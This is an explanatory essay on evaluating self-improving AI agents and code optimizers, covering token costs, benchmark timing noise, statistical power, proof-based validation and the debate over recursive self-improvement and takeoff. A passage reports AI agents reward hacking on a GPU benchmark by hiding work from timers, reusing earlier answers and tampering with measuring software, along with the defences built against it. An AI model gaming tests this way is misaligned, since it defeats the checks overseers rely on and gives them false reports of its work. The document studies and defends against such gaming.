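A language model can propose a change to a program in seconds, but testing whether it helps may take hundreds of runs. Evaluation can take too much computation, give results too noisy to trust, or reward something other than what the developer wanted. Easing one of these problems often makes another worse. For example, a smaller set of test tasks needs less computation, but its scores are noisier, so a bad change is more likely to pass by luck.

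### What agents spend on improving themselves

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured the cost of self-improvement in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes:

total tokens = tokens spent on tasks + tokens spent on self-improvement.

The second term is the "RSI tax" in the paper's title. The paper uses RSI loosely, for any agent that updates its own notes, skills or harness from experience while its model stays fixed.

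The experiment compared six methods, using two models, on 194 tasks. Of these, 105 came from software projects and 89 involved work at a command line. The agents did the tasks in a fixed order, and each task was scored before the agent could learn from it.

Three of the methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, test each proposed change by running the agent again on tasks it has recently finished. The simplest learning method keeps a single note of up to 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model revises the note using records of recent failures, and the new note takes effect without any test. These are the results for one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on the 89 command-line tasks:

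| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens spent on tasks | Tokens spent on self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7% | 186 million | 0 |
| ReasoningBank (stores and looks up lessons) | 69.7% | 190 million | 9 million |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 182 million | 716 million |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 187 million | 418 million |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 184 million | 578 million |
| One note | 78.7% | 214 million | 0.3 million |

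The note matched or beat the three testing methods with both models on both sets of tasks. On average it used 65.6% fewer tokens than Meta-Harness, 68.2% fewer than RRSI and 71.0% fewer than EvoSkill.

Most of the difference came from testing. Verification used 74.8% of Meta-Harness's self-improvement tokens, 78.1% of EvoSkill's and 93.6% of RRSI's. On the tasks in the table, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it had already kept, over two and a half times what it used on the tasks themselves. Part of this retesting was due to the experiment's setup. The original EvoSkill uses a fixed set of test tasks, while this version retested its old programs each time the set changed.

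The note's lead in accuracy, 78.7% to 77.5%, is a single task out of 89, and the command-line tasks ran in only one order, so the difference doesn't mean much. The experiment does show that the extra testing brought no visible advantage in such a short series.

Over a longer series of tasks, testing might save more tokens than it uses. Meta-Harness used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the note did. If it stopped improving itself and kept that saving, it would recover its 578 million tokens after about 1,700 tasks, 19 times as many as in the test. A company that runs an agent on millions of tasks could easily reach that point. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because text that a model reads is priced differently from text that it writes. About 98% of the self-improvement tokens for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill were text that the model read.

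Between 24% and 64% of the self-improvement tokens, depending on the method, went to changes that no later task used. (The note is an exception, since later tasks used every version of it.) The tokens that went to unused changes weren't all wasted, because one purpose of a test is to reject bad changes.

Other systems run short of hardware or money. In Amazon's kernel search, agents had to queue for processors, and Weco's ignition test remained inconclusive because further runs cost too much.

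### Why timings mislead

Even a quick test may not show whether a change made a program faster. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) timed a tiny loop while changing the length of an environment variable, which is text the operating system passes to every program it starts. The loop never used the variable, yet its running time frequently changed by about 33%, and once by almost 300%.

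The cause was where the program's data sat in memory. The operating system loads environment variables first, so a longer variable pushes the program's working data to different addresses. Caches and other parts of a processor handle some addresses faster than others.

Joining a program's compiled files in a different order has a similar effect, because it moves the code. Mytkowicz and colleagues built a version of the Perl interpreter in 33 different orders and compared GCC's -O3 setting with -O2. Depending on the order, -O3 made the program between 8% slower and 10% faster. For five of the 12 programs they tested, the order determined whether -O3 appeared to help or hurt performance.

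Repeating the test doesn't remove this kind of error, because a given order produces the same misleading result every time. The error is a particular problem for an improver because almost any edit moves the code that follows it. A useless edit can therefore make the program faster by accident, and the next edit may undo the speedup.

*STABILIZER* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2013) deals with this by placing a program's functions and data at random addresses and moving the functions again every half-second, so that a single run averages over many layouts. It slows a typical program by about 7%, but the slowdown affects the old and new versions alike.

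They used the tool to compare LLVM's -O3 with -O2 on 18 programs. Nine programs showed a statistically significant difference, but three of those ran slower with -O3. Across the whole set, the p-value was 0.264, which means that if -O3 made no difference, a result at least this strong would still turn up about a quarter of the time. -O3 may still help, but 18 programs weren't enough to detect a benefit. Estimates of yearly progress in compilers need the same caution, since a gain of 1% a year is much smaller than the effect of layout on some programs.

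Compiler developers face this problem whenever they test a new optimization. According to *Towards ameliorating measurement bias in evaluating performance of generate code* (2016), a talk at the European LLVM Developers' Meeting, optimizations that clearly improve the code commonly make some benchmarks slower.

### How many runs a small gain needs

Once the layout varies at random, more runs do help, and a standard formula gives the number:

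runs per version ≈ 15.7 × (variation / speedup)².

The variation is the standard deviation of the running time, as a percentage of the average. The factor 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². With the 1.96, a change that has no effect appears to make a difference only 5% of the time. With the 0.84, the test detects a real speedup of the given size 80% of the time, a rate known as its power.

For a program that takes about a minute and varies by 2% between runs, the formula gives:

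| Speedup to detect | Runs per version | Time to test both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63 | 2.1 hours |
| 0.5% | 251 | 8.4 hours |
| 0.25% | 1,005 | 33.5 hours |

Halving the speedup quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Testing therefore makes diminishing returns worse, because an improver that has used up the large gains has to search longer for each small one and then run more tests to confirm it. Halving the variation between runs cuts the number needed to a quarter. MAGPIE reduced this variation by counting instructions instead of measuring time.

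The 5% limit on false alarms is also too loose for a long search. Suppose an improver proposes 1,000 edits, of which 10 make the program 1% faster and the other 990 do nothing. With 63 runs per version, it finds about eight of the ten good edits. The useless edits produce about 50 false alarms, and half of those look like speedups, so it also accepts about 25 useless edits, roughly three-quarters of all the edits it accepts. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave less than one useless edit on average, but each comparison would take about 137 runs per version instead of 63. A search can avoid some of these extra runs by giving every edit a few runs and repeating the test only for the promising ones.

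Testing a change takes even more runs for agents, whose tests usually end in a pass or a fail. If an agent solves 60% of its tasks, confirming a rise to 65% takes about 1,470 attempts per version, and confirming a rise to 61% takes about 37,500. Comparing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of attempts needed. But a benchmark with 60 or 100 tasks still can't reliably detect a gain of one or two percentage points, which may be all a single good edit brings.

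### Passing the test without doing the job

Extra runs don't help if the test measures the wrong thing, as early results in automatic program repair showed. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar repair tools. Most of the patches didn't give the right answers even on the tests they were supposed to have passed, because the software that ran those tests was faulty.

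The overwhelming majority of the patches were wrong, and most of the accepted ones amounted to deleting part of what the program did. If a test checks only that a program no longer crashes on a certain file, a patch can pass by removing the feature that reads such files. Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that only deletes functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as the three earlier tools, and at least as many that passed the tests.

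Besides skipping work, an improver can raise its score on a speed test by interfering with the timing. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) lists documented cases in which generated code exploited faults in the testing software or the timing method, including cases from two 2025 GPU projects, CUDA-L1 and Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer. It also cites an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the GPU kernels that one optimization system had accepted.

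NVIDIA met the problem while building the benchmark that Amazon's kernel search later used. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to produce a fast baseline kernel for each task. Their checks flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking. In these submissions, the agents had hidden work from the timer, reused answers from an earlier run, tampered with the measuring software or calculated less precisely than the task required. The team rejected these submissions as baselines. The 14.5% includes only what the checks caught, so the true share may be higher.

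The benchmark now has several defences. It varies the inputs, clears the processor's cache before each timing and checks that the timing functions are still the original ones. A language model reads every submission before it runs, and people review any kernel that might become a new baseline. A kernel that appears to run faster than the hardware allows also triggers an inspection. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend AI chips, has similar rules in its specification and gives credit for speed only if the submitted kernel did the measured work itself.

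Such defences also exclude some legitimate techniques. For example, some programs save time by running several streams of work at once, but NVIDIA's benchmark doesn't let a kernel do this because it could hide work there. New exploits still appear occasionally.

Even a rare exploit can do a lot of damage, because a search keeps whatever scores highest. If one kernel in a thousand exploits a flaw in the timing and appears ten times as fast as the rest, the search will probably choose it and build on it. Qu and colleagues warn that every checker has gaps and that a search good at finding fast kernels will also find those gaps, so the checker has to improve along with the search.

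### Tests that the improver never sees

Held-out tests make it harder to overfit a program to the visible ones. AIDE², for instance, used hidden grades to reject many rewrites that had better public scores.

The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests can be large. Ye and colleagues had agents translate 7zip, a file compression program, into another programming language. The agents wrote their own tests by comparing the translation with the original. The finished translation passed 541 of 579 of those tests (93%), but only 554 of 883 hidden ones (63%). The agents don't seem to have cheated. Their own list still had 938 features or behaviours to check when the budget ran out, and a translation can easily be wrong where nobody has tested it.

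Hidden tests become less useful if an improver uses them too often. Each decision to keep or discard a change reveals a little about how to pass them, and over many rounds the program can overfit to them too. The usual remedy is to get an unbiased final score from a separate set of tasks that the search never uses. Those tasks can't guide the improver, though, and somebody has to write and run them. Hidden tests can also miss the same faults as the visible ones. If neither set includes large inputs, a program that crashes on them can pass both.

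### Proofs in place of tests

When a change is meant to make a program faster without affecting its output, a proof can replace the correctness tests. LLVM's developers often use a tool called Alive2 for this. It turns the code before and after an optimization into logical formulas, and a solver searches for an input for which the new code gives a result that the old code doesn't allow.

Alive2 has three main limits. It can run out of time on long or complicated code. It works with one size of number at a time, so a proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit ones. It also follows a loop for only a fixed number of repetitions, so it misses errors that appear only in later repetitions.

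Language models can now write proofs that go beyond these limits. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Trivet, a tool that uses Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Trivet fills in the routine parts of a proof and leaves the difficult steps to the model. If Lean rejects the proof as invalid, the model tries again, so the model's mistakes slow the process but can't let a faulty optimization through.

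Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 optimizations, half of them incorrect. It proved all 74 correct optimizations and found counterexamples for 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. Alive2 validated only 20 of the 30 correct optimizations that had no loops and used numbers of a fixed size. But the optimizations tested are fairly small pieces of code, and Trivet handles only a restricted class of loops.

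Ye and colleagues used proofs for larger rewrites. They gave an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol a function in Lean and asked for a faster version, with a proof that both versions return the same result for every input. The old function defines what counts as correct, so nobody has to write a separate specification. The agent succeeded for 156 of 189 functions. Across all 189, the average speedup was 1.85 times but the median was only 1.12, because a few functions became thousands of times faster. The largest speedup, about 128,000 times, came from replacing a step-by-step sum with a formula, as in the earlier example of adding the numbers from 1 to N. Requiring a proof would also have exposed the careless version of that formula that fails when N is 50,000.

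The gains were smaller on whole programs. Ye and colleagues translated existing applications into Lean and had the agent speed up 17 of them. It rewrote 92 functions, which became 1.86 times as fast on average, but the applications became only 1.12 times as fast because the rest of their code stayed the same.

The translation lost far more speed than the rewrites recovered, and the optimized Lean applications ran at about 15% of the speed of the originals. The proofs compare the new Lean code with the old Lean code, not with the original program, so any mistake in the translation remains. Across 40 translated programs, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. The method doesn't yet cover functions that read files or use a network.

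A proof that two functions are equivalent doesn't show which is faster, so speed still has to be measured, and the measurements are noisy. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that timed pairs of identical programs and found an average apparent speedup of 12%. To guard against this, they ran nine paired trials for each function and alternated the order.

Much of Lean's own compiler is written in Lean, so agents could in principle use the same method to speed up the system that runs their programs, which Ye and colleagues suggest as future work. Each step of this self-optimization would have a proof, but like other compiler optimizations, it would preserve the compiler's output. An agent that rewrites its own prompts or search rules is supposed to behave differently afterwards, so a proof of equivalence can't be used to judge the change.

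### Choosing changes without running them

Another way to reduce testing for such agents is to predict which edits are worth testing. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, trained a simple statistical model to predict an edit's score from its text and the success rate of the agent that proposed it. At each of 24 steps, the system considers eight proposed edits and tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

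With GPT-4o on short Python problems, the final agent solved 87.0% of held-out problems, up from 81.2% for the starting agent. The score was 84.2% when the method ignored the text of the edit, and 85.1% when it chose parents the way the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. The 1.9-point lead over the Huxley method could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 4.7. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods were almost equal on these problems, at 86.6% and 86.5%. The largest lead over the Huxley method came with GPT-4o on the Polyglot exercises, where the final agent scored 28.4%, compared with 25.7% for the Huxley method and 22.0% for the starting agent.

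The predicted scores matched the measured ones only weakly, at between 0.18 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. Collecting the predictor's training data also took 86% of all the test runs on the Python problems. The comparison is fair because all the methods had the same total number of runs, but a predictor that needs so much data saves few test runs unless it keeps working for many more steps.

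Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed task scores from the search altogether. In their system, ELITE, a coding agent examines its own code, proposes several improvements and builds each one separately, starting from the same version. A language model then reads the results, decides which changes work together and combines them in a new agent. Automatic checks confirm that the agent still starts and can use its tools, but don't measure how well it solves problems.

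On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of real programming problems, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but their searches took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long as ELITE's. ELITE trailed the Huxley-Gödel Machine by less than two tasks, and 60 tasks are too few to tell whether leaving out the scores did any harm. Without the basic checks, however, performance collapsed.

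The result fits with the success of the simple note, which also took effect untested. In both cases, a language model could apparently recognize a useful change to an agent by reading it, perhaps because people have written so much about how to build agents. This may not hold for changes that go beyond what the model knows, and it doesn't hold for kernels on AI chips, which even a strong model rarely got right without feedback. Ren and colleagues still had to run the benchmark at the end to find out whether their agent had improved.

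## Are compilers and EURISKO good evidence about AI that improves itself?

Compilers are poor evidence about whether an AI system could keep improving itself, because the rule that stops them from doing so doesn't apply to AI. EURISKO is better evidence, since it could change the way it made improvements and still slowed down, but it is a single case and its slowdown has several possible explanations. Both are more useful for showing what limits self-improvement, such as slow testing or dependence on people.

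### The argument from precedent

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued against an intelligence explosion in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a March 2021 New Yorker essay. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang thinks the idea becomes less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. He uses compilers as a precedent, arguing that a compiler that compiles itself gets better only up to a point and that nothing suggests other programs would escape the same limit.

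This argument rests on past cases and doesn't need a proof that endless improvement is impossible. Programmers have compiled compilers with themselves for decades, and the process reliably ends at a fixed point. EURISKO could rewrite even its rules for rewriting rules, and it stalled too. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* adds examples from outside software. Teachers train the next generation of teachers, better chips run the software that engineers use to design chips, and evolution changes mutation rates, which affect later evolution. None of these has led to a runaway process. Anyone who expects AI to behave differently therefore has to give a reason beyond the fact that AI can work on AI.

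According to *Until Its Time Comes*, a mostly sympathetic reply to Chiang, he accepts that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilization as a whole, but not in individuals. On this view, a clever program is like a clever inventor, who depends on other people for nearly everything they use.

However, compilers all stop improving for the same reason, so a thousand of them are hardly more evidence than one. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* also concedes that feedback often causes explosive growth for a while, as it did with smartphones. This pattern supports the view that growth eventually ends, but not that it ends early.

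### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky had already discussed compilers in 2008, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. A compiler has to preserve what a program does, so compiling itself makes it faster but no better at optimizing. The essay compares this to buying one bond and spending the interest instead of reinvesting it. A system that finds better ideas is different, because one of those ideas may be a better way to look for improvements.

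Yudkowsky made a broader version of this argument in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Natural selection has produced increasingly complicated animals, but selection itself has hardly changed. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, but with much the same brains as the first farmers. In both cases, the improvements barely change the process that produces them. An AI that could redesign itself completely could change every part of that process, so Yudkowsky thinks past growth is a poor guide to how such an AI would grow.

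EURISKO is harder to dismiss than compilers, because Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than people or natural selection. He attributed its slowdown to a lack of "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. EURISKO's changes were either blind or came from simple rules. His explanation is plausible, but nobody can measure insight separately from success, so it would fit any system that stopped improving. It remains untested, as do Lenat's own two explanations.

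In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested that self-improvement might need a minimum level of ability. A mouse would do little better than chance at redesigning mice, and an AI might likewise contribute almost nothing to its own design until it was good at computer science. He guessed that a takeoff would require much more than an improved compiler or genetic algorithm, but much less than a fast AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann running many lines of research at once. He reasoned that if even that AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either.

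If such a threshold exists, failures below it are weak evidence about systems above it. But a believer could then explain away every failure. Yudkowsky partly guards against this by counting failures as evidence. Researchers keep building systems that combine intelligence and amount of search in a way no earlier system matched, and none has begun to improve itself rapidly, so he gives the next one much less than a 50% chance of doing so.

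### A test for a loop that accelerates

*Sustained Strong Recursion* proposes testing whether a loop is strong enough to matter by adding to what the process has already produced and seeing whether it then produces more quickly. For example, suppose someone unexpectedly receives $10,000. If they always invest half of any extra money, their income rises from then on, but if they buy one $100 bond a year whatever happens, the windfall makes no lasting difference.

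Yudkowsky applied the test to computer chips. He imagined giving Intel's engineers in 2008 computers from 2018, in sealed boxes so that they couldn't copy the design. He guessed that the time for chips to double in power would fall from 18 months to about 17, and that using computers from 1998 would lengthen it to about 19. On these guesses, better chips speed up chip design only slightly, because computing power isn't what mainly limits the engineers. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a 1998 machine. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together. Neither had Intel's figures, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

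The loop would be far stronger if the engineers themselves ran on the chips. Yudkowsky imagined them as software copies of human brains, so that a chip twice as fast would let them do twice as much research in a calendar year. Let t be calendar time, y the total research time that the engineers have experienced, and R(y) the computer speed that this much research makes possible. Then

dy/dt = R(y).

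For human engineers, research time passes at the same rate as calendar time, so the speed of computers is simply R(t). Suppose R doubles with every 18 months of research. If the software engineers move to new chips after each doubling, the first takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and the total never passes 36 months. If they move to faster chips continuously, we can write R(y) as e^y in suitable units, and the solution is

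y = −ln(C − t),

which becomes infinite at time C, after about 26 months. Physical limits would prevent this, and Yudkowsky offered the scenario as an illustration of a strong loop, not a forecast. It clearly passes the test. Chips six doublings better would make the engineers work 64 times as fast.

But the equation produces acceleration only while R is rising. Suppose chip design stalls until the engineers have done another ten years of research. During that time R is flat, so research time accumulates at a constant rate, dy/dt. At 64 times human speed, the delay would last about eight calendar weeks. If R stayed flat permanently, the engineers would never get any faster. After its single gain, a compiler that compiles itself doesn't get any faster either.

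Between these cases, R can keep rising as y grows, but by less and less. If R(y) = √y, the solution starting from zero is y = t²/4, and computer speed is t/2. Human engineers would have reached only √t. The loop therefore makes computers much faster in the long run, but speed rises by the same amount each year and never explodes.

The swap test for improvers tests the same idea experimentally. It replaces an earlier improver with a later one and measures whether improvement speeds up.

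### Hanson's objections

Hanson argued that loops of mutual improvement are common and rarely accelerate growth. One kind of tool helps people improve another, which helps them improve a third, which may help with the first. A set of tools sometimes improves very quickly this way, but the burst usually ends. In *Foom Debate, Again* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson counts only three sudden and lasting rises in the growth rate over the last few million years: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Many dozens of other factors had no such effect. Hanson grants that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be new and could matter, but thinks one more factor is unlikely to cause a sudden jump unless there is a specific reason to expect it.

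Hanson's main example is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools, including tools for improving those tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team seemed ideally placed to pull ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools apparently hadn't made it dramatically more productive, even at improving tools.

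Hanson concluded from this that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky concluded that the loop was too weak, because the mouse did little to make the team better at inventing. Both explanations could be true. A company with very many AI agents might generate many of the small insights itself, but it would still have to learn from users what works.

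In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson also questioned the word "recursion". If it means a loop in which each factor encourages the next, many such loops don't accelerate. If it means accelerating growth, then whether self-improving AI would be recursive is the question in dispute. He added that the equation leaves out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky replied that most AI systems wouldn't take off, and that a loop could stall for a billion years if its output stayed flat. The disagreement is therefore about how R behaves for AI, which the equation doesn't settle.

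Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to answer this question. Hanson prefers concepts that economists have already tested on real cases of growth, because it is easy to invent new ones that only sound right. Yudkowsky objects that everyone picks different precedents. Hanson picks economic revolutions, the futurist Ray Kurzweil picks Moore's law, and a sceptic picks past predictions of a new world, all of which failed. Precedents work well when the new case resembles the old ones. For example, the best guide to when someone will finish their Christmas shopping is when they finished last year. But precedents become less reliable when the cause of a trend changes. Human engineers working at human speed produced Moore's law, so the trend may not hold if faster engineers replace them.

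That is a good reason to distrust a simple extrapolation, but it doesn't show that progress would explode. Yudkowsky's evidence that it would comes partly from human evolution, which didn't take ten times as long to produce each further step in intelligence. But those steps are hard to measure, and evolution worked on brains, not on software rewriting itself.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's view that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a decade-long transition in the next few centuries. After that, it may double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. But he doubts that one small project could improve itself over a weekend and overtake everyone else.

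### Yampolskiy's limits

Yampolskiy collects reasons why self-improvement might fail or level off. Physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can do. Some problems also have a best possible answer. Computers have solved checkers, for instance, so more intelligence cannot improve on perfect play.

Other limits could matter much sooner:

- A change that makes a system better at chess may make it worse at poker, so the system needs some way to decide what counts as an improvement. The last two rewrites that AIDE² accepted involved such a trade-off.
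- A system has to judge successors that may be more capable than it is, and nobody has a good test for intelligence above the tester's own level.
- Small bugs can escape detection and build up over many versions, until they damage the system's work or its judgement of the next version.
- A system may become too complicated to understand itself. A squirrel can't work out how a squirrel's brain operates, and a more intelligent system has a more complicated design to understand.

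Yampolskiy also reports Matt Mahoney's mathematical limit on how much information a program can gain by repeatedly rewriting itself without outside input. The limit is based on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reproduce the program. To reproduce version n, a computer needs only the original program and the number n, which takes about log₂ n binary digits to write. After a million rewrites, the description is only about 20 digits longer, so by this measure the program has gained almost no information.

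Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion, because a program can become far more useful without becoming more complex in this sense. For example, a list of the best move in every chess position has a very short description (the rules of chess and an instruction to search all possible games), but no computer today could produce the list. The limit also doesn't apply to a system that runs experiments or reads new data, because such a system isn't isolated.

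Yampolskiy's paper also includes a weaker argument that nothing has improved when a program writes a better program to solve some problem, because the original could already solve it by writing the better one. By that reasoning, a student who can learn calculus already knows it. The argument leaves out how long the solution takes, which is usually what matters.

Yampolskiy doesn't conclude that recursive self-improvement is impossible. The physical limits are probably very far away, so a system could level off and still seem superintelligent to us. He expects the debate to continue until somebody finds an insurmountable obstacle or builds a working example.

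### Fixed and open specifications

A compiler's specification is fixed, but AI developers usually want a new model to give better answers than the old one. The compiler precedent therefore doesn't apply to improvements in a model's abilities.

Compilers are good evidence about the part of AI engineering that only makes things faster. A GPU kernel must give the same results after optimization, to within the permitted rounding error, so the gains from optimizing it are limited by the hardware and by the kernel's share of the total running time, as with AlphaEvolve's kernel for training Gemini. EURISKO had an open specification, so it is the closer precedent for changes in an AI's abilities.

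### Does the improver get better?

Unlike a compiler's optimizations, EURISKO's rules improved for a while before progress slowed. The slowdown shows that letting a program edit the part of itself that makes improvements is not enough to keep it improving. This lesson applies well to systems that rewrite the harness around a fixed model, which have also tended to level off.

It transfers less well to AI development as a whole, where developers keep replacing the model. Tests by Jiang and colleagues showed that newer and larger models are clearly better improvers. But making those models took people and a great deal of computing, so this doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. The direct evidence from swap tests is mixed. Weco's test was inconclusive, and MetaRSI's favoured the revised improver.

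### New information

A compiler gets new information only from a profile and soon uses that up. EURISKO could learn from simulated battles, but it depended heavily on the rules and concepts Lenat had given it.

Language models have absorbed much of the everyday knowledge that Lenat came to think EURISKO lacked. His other explanation for EURISKO's failure was that random changes often break code, and language models break code less often than random changes do. EURISKO's failure is therefore weak evidence about a system built on a language model, whichever explanation is right. Such a system can still get stuck when its feedback is uninformative, as Zhou's did in NetHack, but it can also run new experiments to learn more.

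### The cost of testing

Compilers and EURISKO are, if anything, too favourable as precedents for self-improvement, because their results could be checked quickly. Checking that two copies of a compiler match takes seconds, and EURISKO could test a fleet in a simulated battle. Researchers may need a training run lasting weeks to find out whether a new way of training a large model works. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that few people now think AI could take off overnight, because experiments and training runs take time, but it describes a takeoff within months as possible.

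The limit on testing therefore also applies to AI, and it should matter more there than it did for compilers. Better AI could ease it by choosing more informative experiments or by predicting results from smaller ones, but it would still have to run some experiments, however quickly it came up with ideas.

### How much of the work the loop does

Neither compilers nor EURISKO improved for long without human help. Programmers write a compiler's optimizations, and the compiler only applies them. Lenat kept pruning EURISKO's rules himself. People also supply AI companies with money, chips and electricity. Yampolskiy cites J. Storrs Hall's suggestion that an AI might do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to compete with specialists such as Intel.

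As long as people do part of the work, Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit would be a hundred times. Precedents such as compilers and EURISKO apply to AI development while people do a large share of the work, but they become a poorer guide as that share shrinks.

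That share may shrink soon. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast that the leading American AI companies would automate large fractions of their research and engineering, and that their effective workforces would grow from thousands to tens and then hundreds of thousands, the vast majority of them AI. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. Even if AI did all the research, the reinvestment factor k could be below 1, because each improvement might still be harder to make than the last.

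## What do growth models and recent measurements of AI research add?

Growth models describe, in measurable quantities, the conditions under which AI research would speed itself up. One rough estimate from 2026 puts the feedback at a little over half the strength needed for this. Other measurements show AI systems doing more of the research and choosing experiments much better than before, but none shows that AI's contributions caused its progress to accelerate.

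### When research speeds itself up

Economists often model research as a process whose speed depends on how much effort goes in and how hard the remaining ideas are to find. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing, and R the research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles, unless research effort rises.

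The feedback comes from AI systems that can replace researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if λ/β exceeds 1. Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

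| | λ/β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| β = 0.5 | 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Efficiency rises by the same amount every year when β is 2, so its percentage growth falls over time. With β at 0.5, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months.

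The ratio λ/β plays the part of the reinvestment factor k, with gains counted in percent. In this model, 1% more research effort, kept up for a long time, makes software about λ/β percent more efficient. That software supplies λ/β percent more effort, which raises efficiency again, so the original 1% grows to

1 + k + k² + … percent, where k = λ/β.

If k is 0.5, the total is 2%, and if k is 1 or more, there is no limit. A k below 1 limits only what an extra push can achieve. Efficiency keeps rising because the AI researchers keep working, though the percentage gains get smaller over time.

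### Estimates of the ratio

Ideas get harder to find in most industries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that steady growth has needed more and more researchers in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same pattern, so a fixed number of people would not make accelerating progress there either.

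That result concerns only β, and whether λ is larger than β in software is much less certain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a 2024 study by Erdil and others that found a ratio of λ to β above 1 possible, on evidence that was imperfect and varied between fields. Small errors in this ratio can reverse the conclusion. If the estimate for a field is 1.1 and the true value is 20% lower, research there slows down instead of exploding.

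Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the loop is in AI research today. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score for AI models, and asked how much each extra point raises AI research productivity. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much faster AI engineers have worked since coding agents arrived suggest about 9%, which gives a k of about 0.6 (9 divided by 15).

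The 9% is a rough estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues see plenty of evidence that it has been rising. They therefore think the loop is not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon. They also warn that AI might improve quickly at narrow tasks, such as optimizing training code, without getting much better at other work.

The value of k also depends on whether we consider one laboratory or all of them. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold and extends it to groups of laboratories. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.6 more units there and, through published papers, shared tools and people who change jobs, 0.5 units at the other. Each laboratory's gains would fade on its own, with a k of 0.6, but the two together have a k of 1.1, so their gains grow. An estimate from inside a single company could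 miss this growth.

### Can researchers replace computers?

AI research needs computers for experiments as well as people or AI systems to plan them. Better software can supply more AI systems that do research without supplying more computers. If every new idea needs a large training run, most of those systems will have to wait, as the agents did in Amazon's kernel search.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of computers, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the shortage limits effective research effort however many researchers there are. The table uses the standard formula with equal weights for the two inputs, and shows how much effective research effort rises when computing stays the same.

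| Increase in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 times | 32 times | 266 times |

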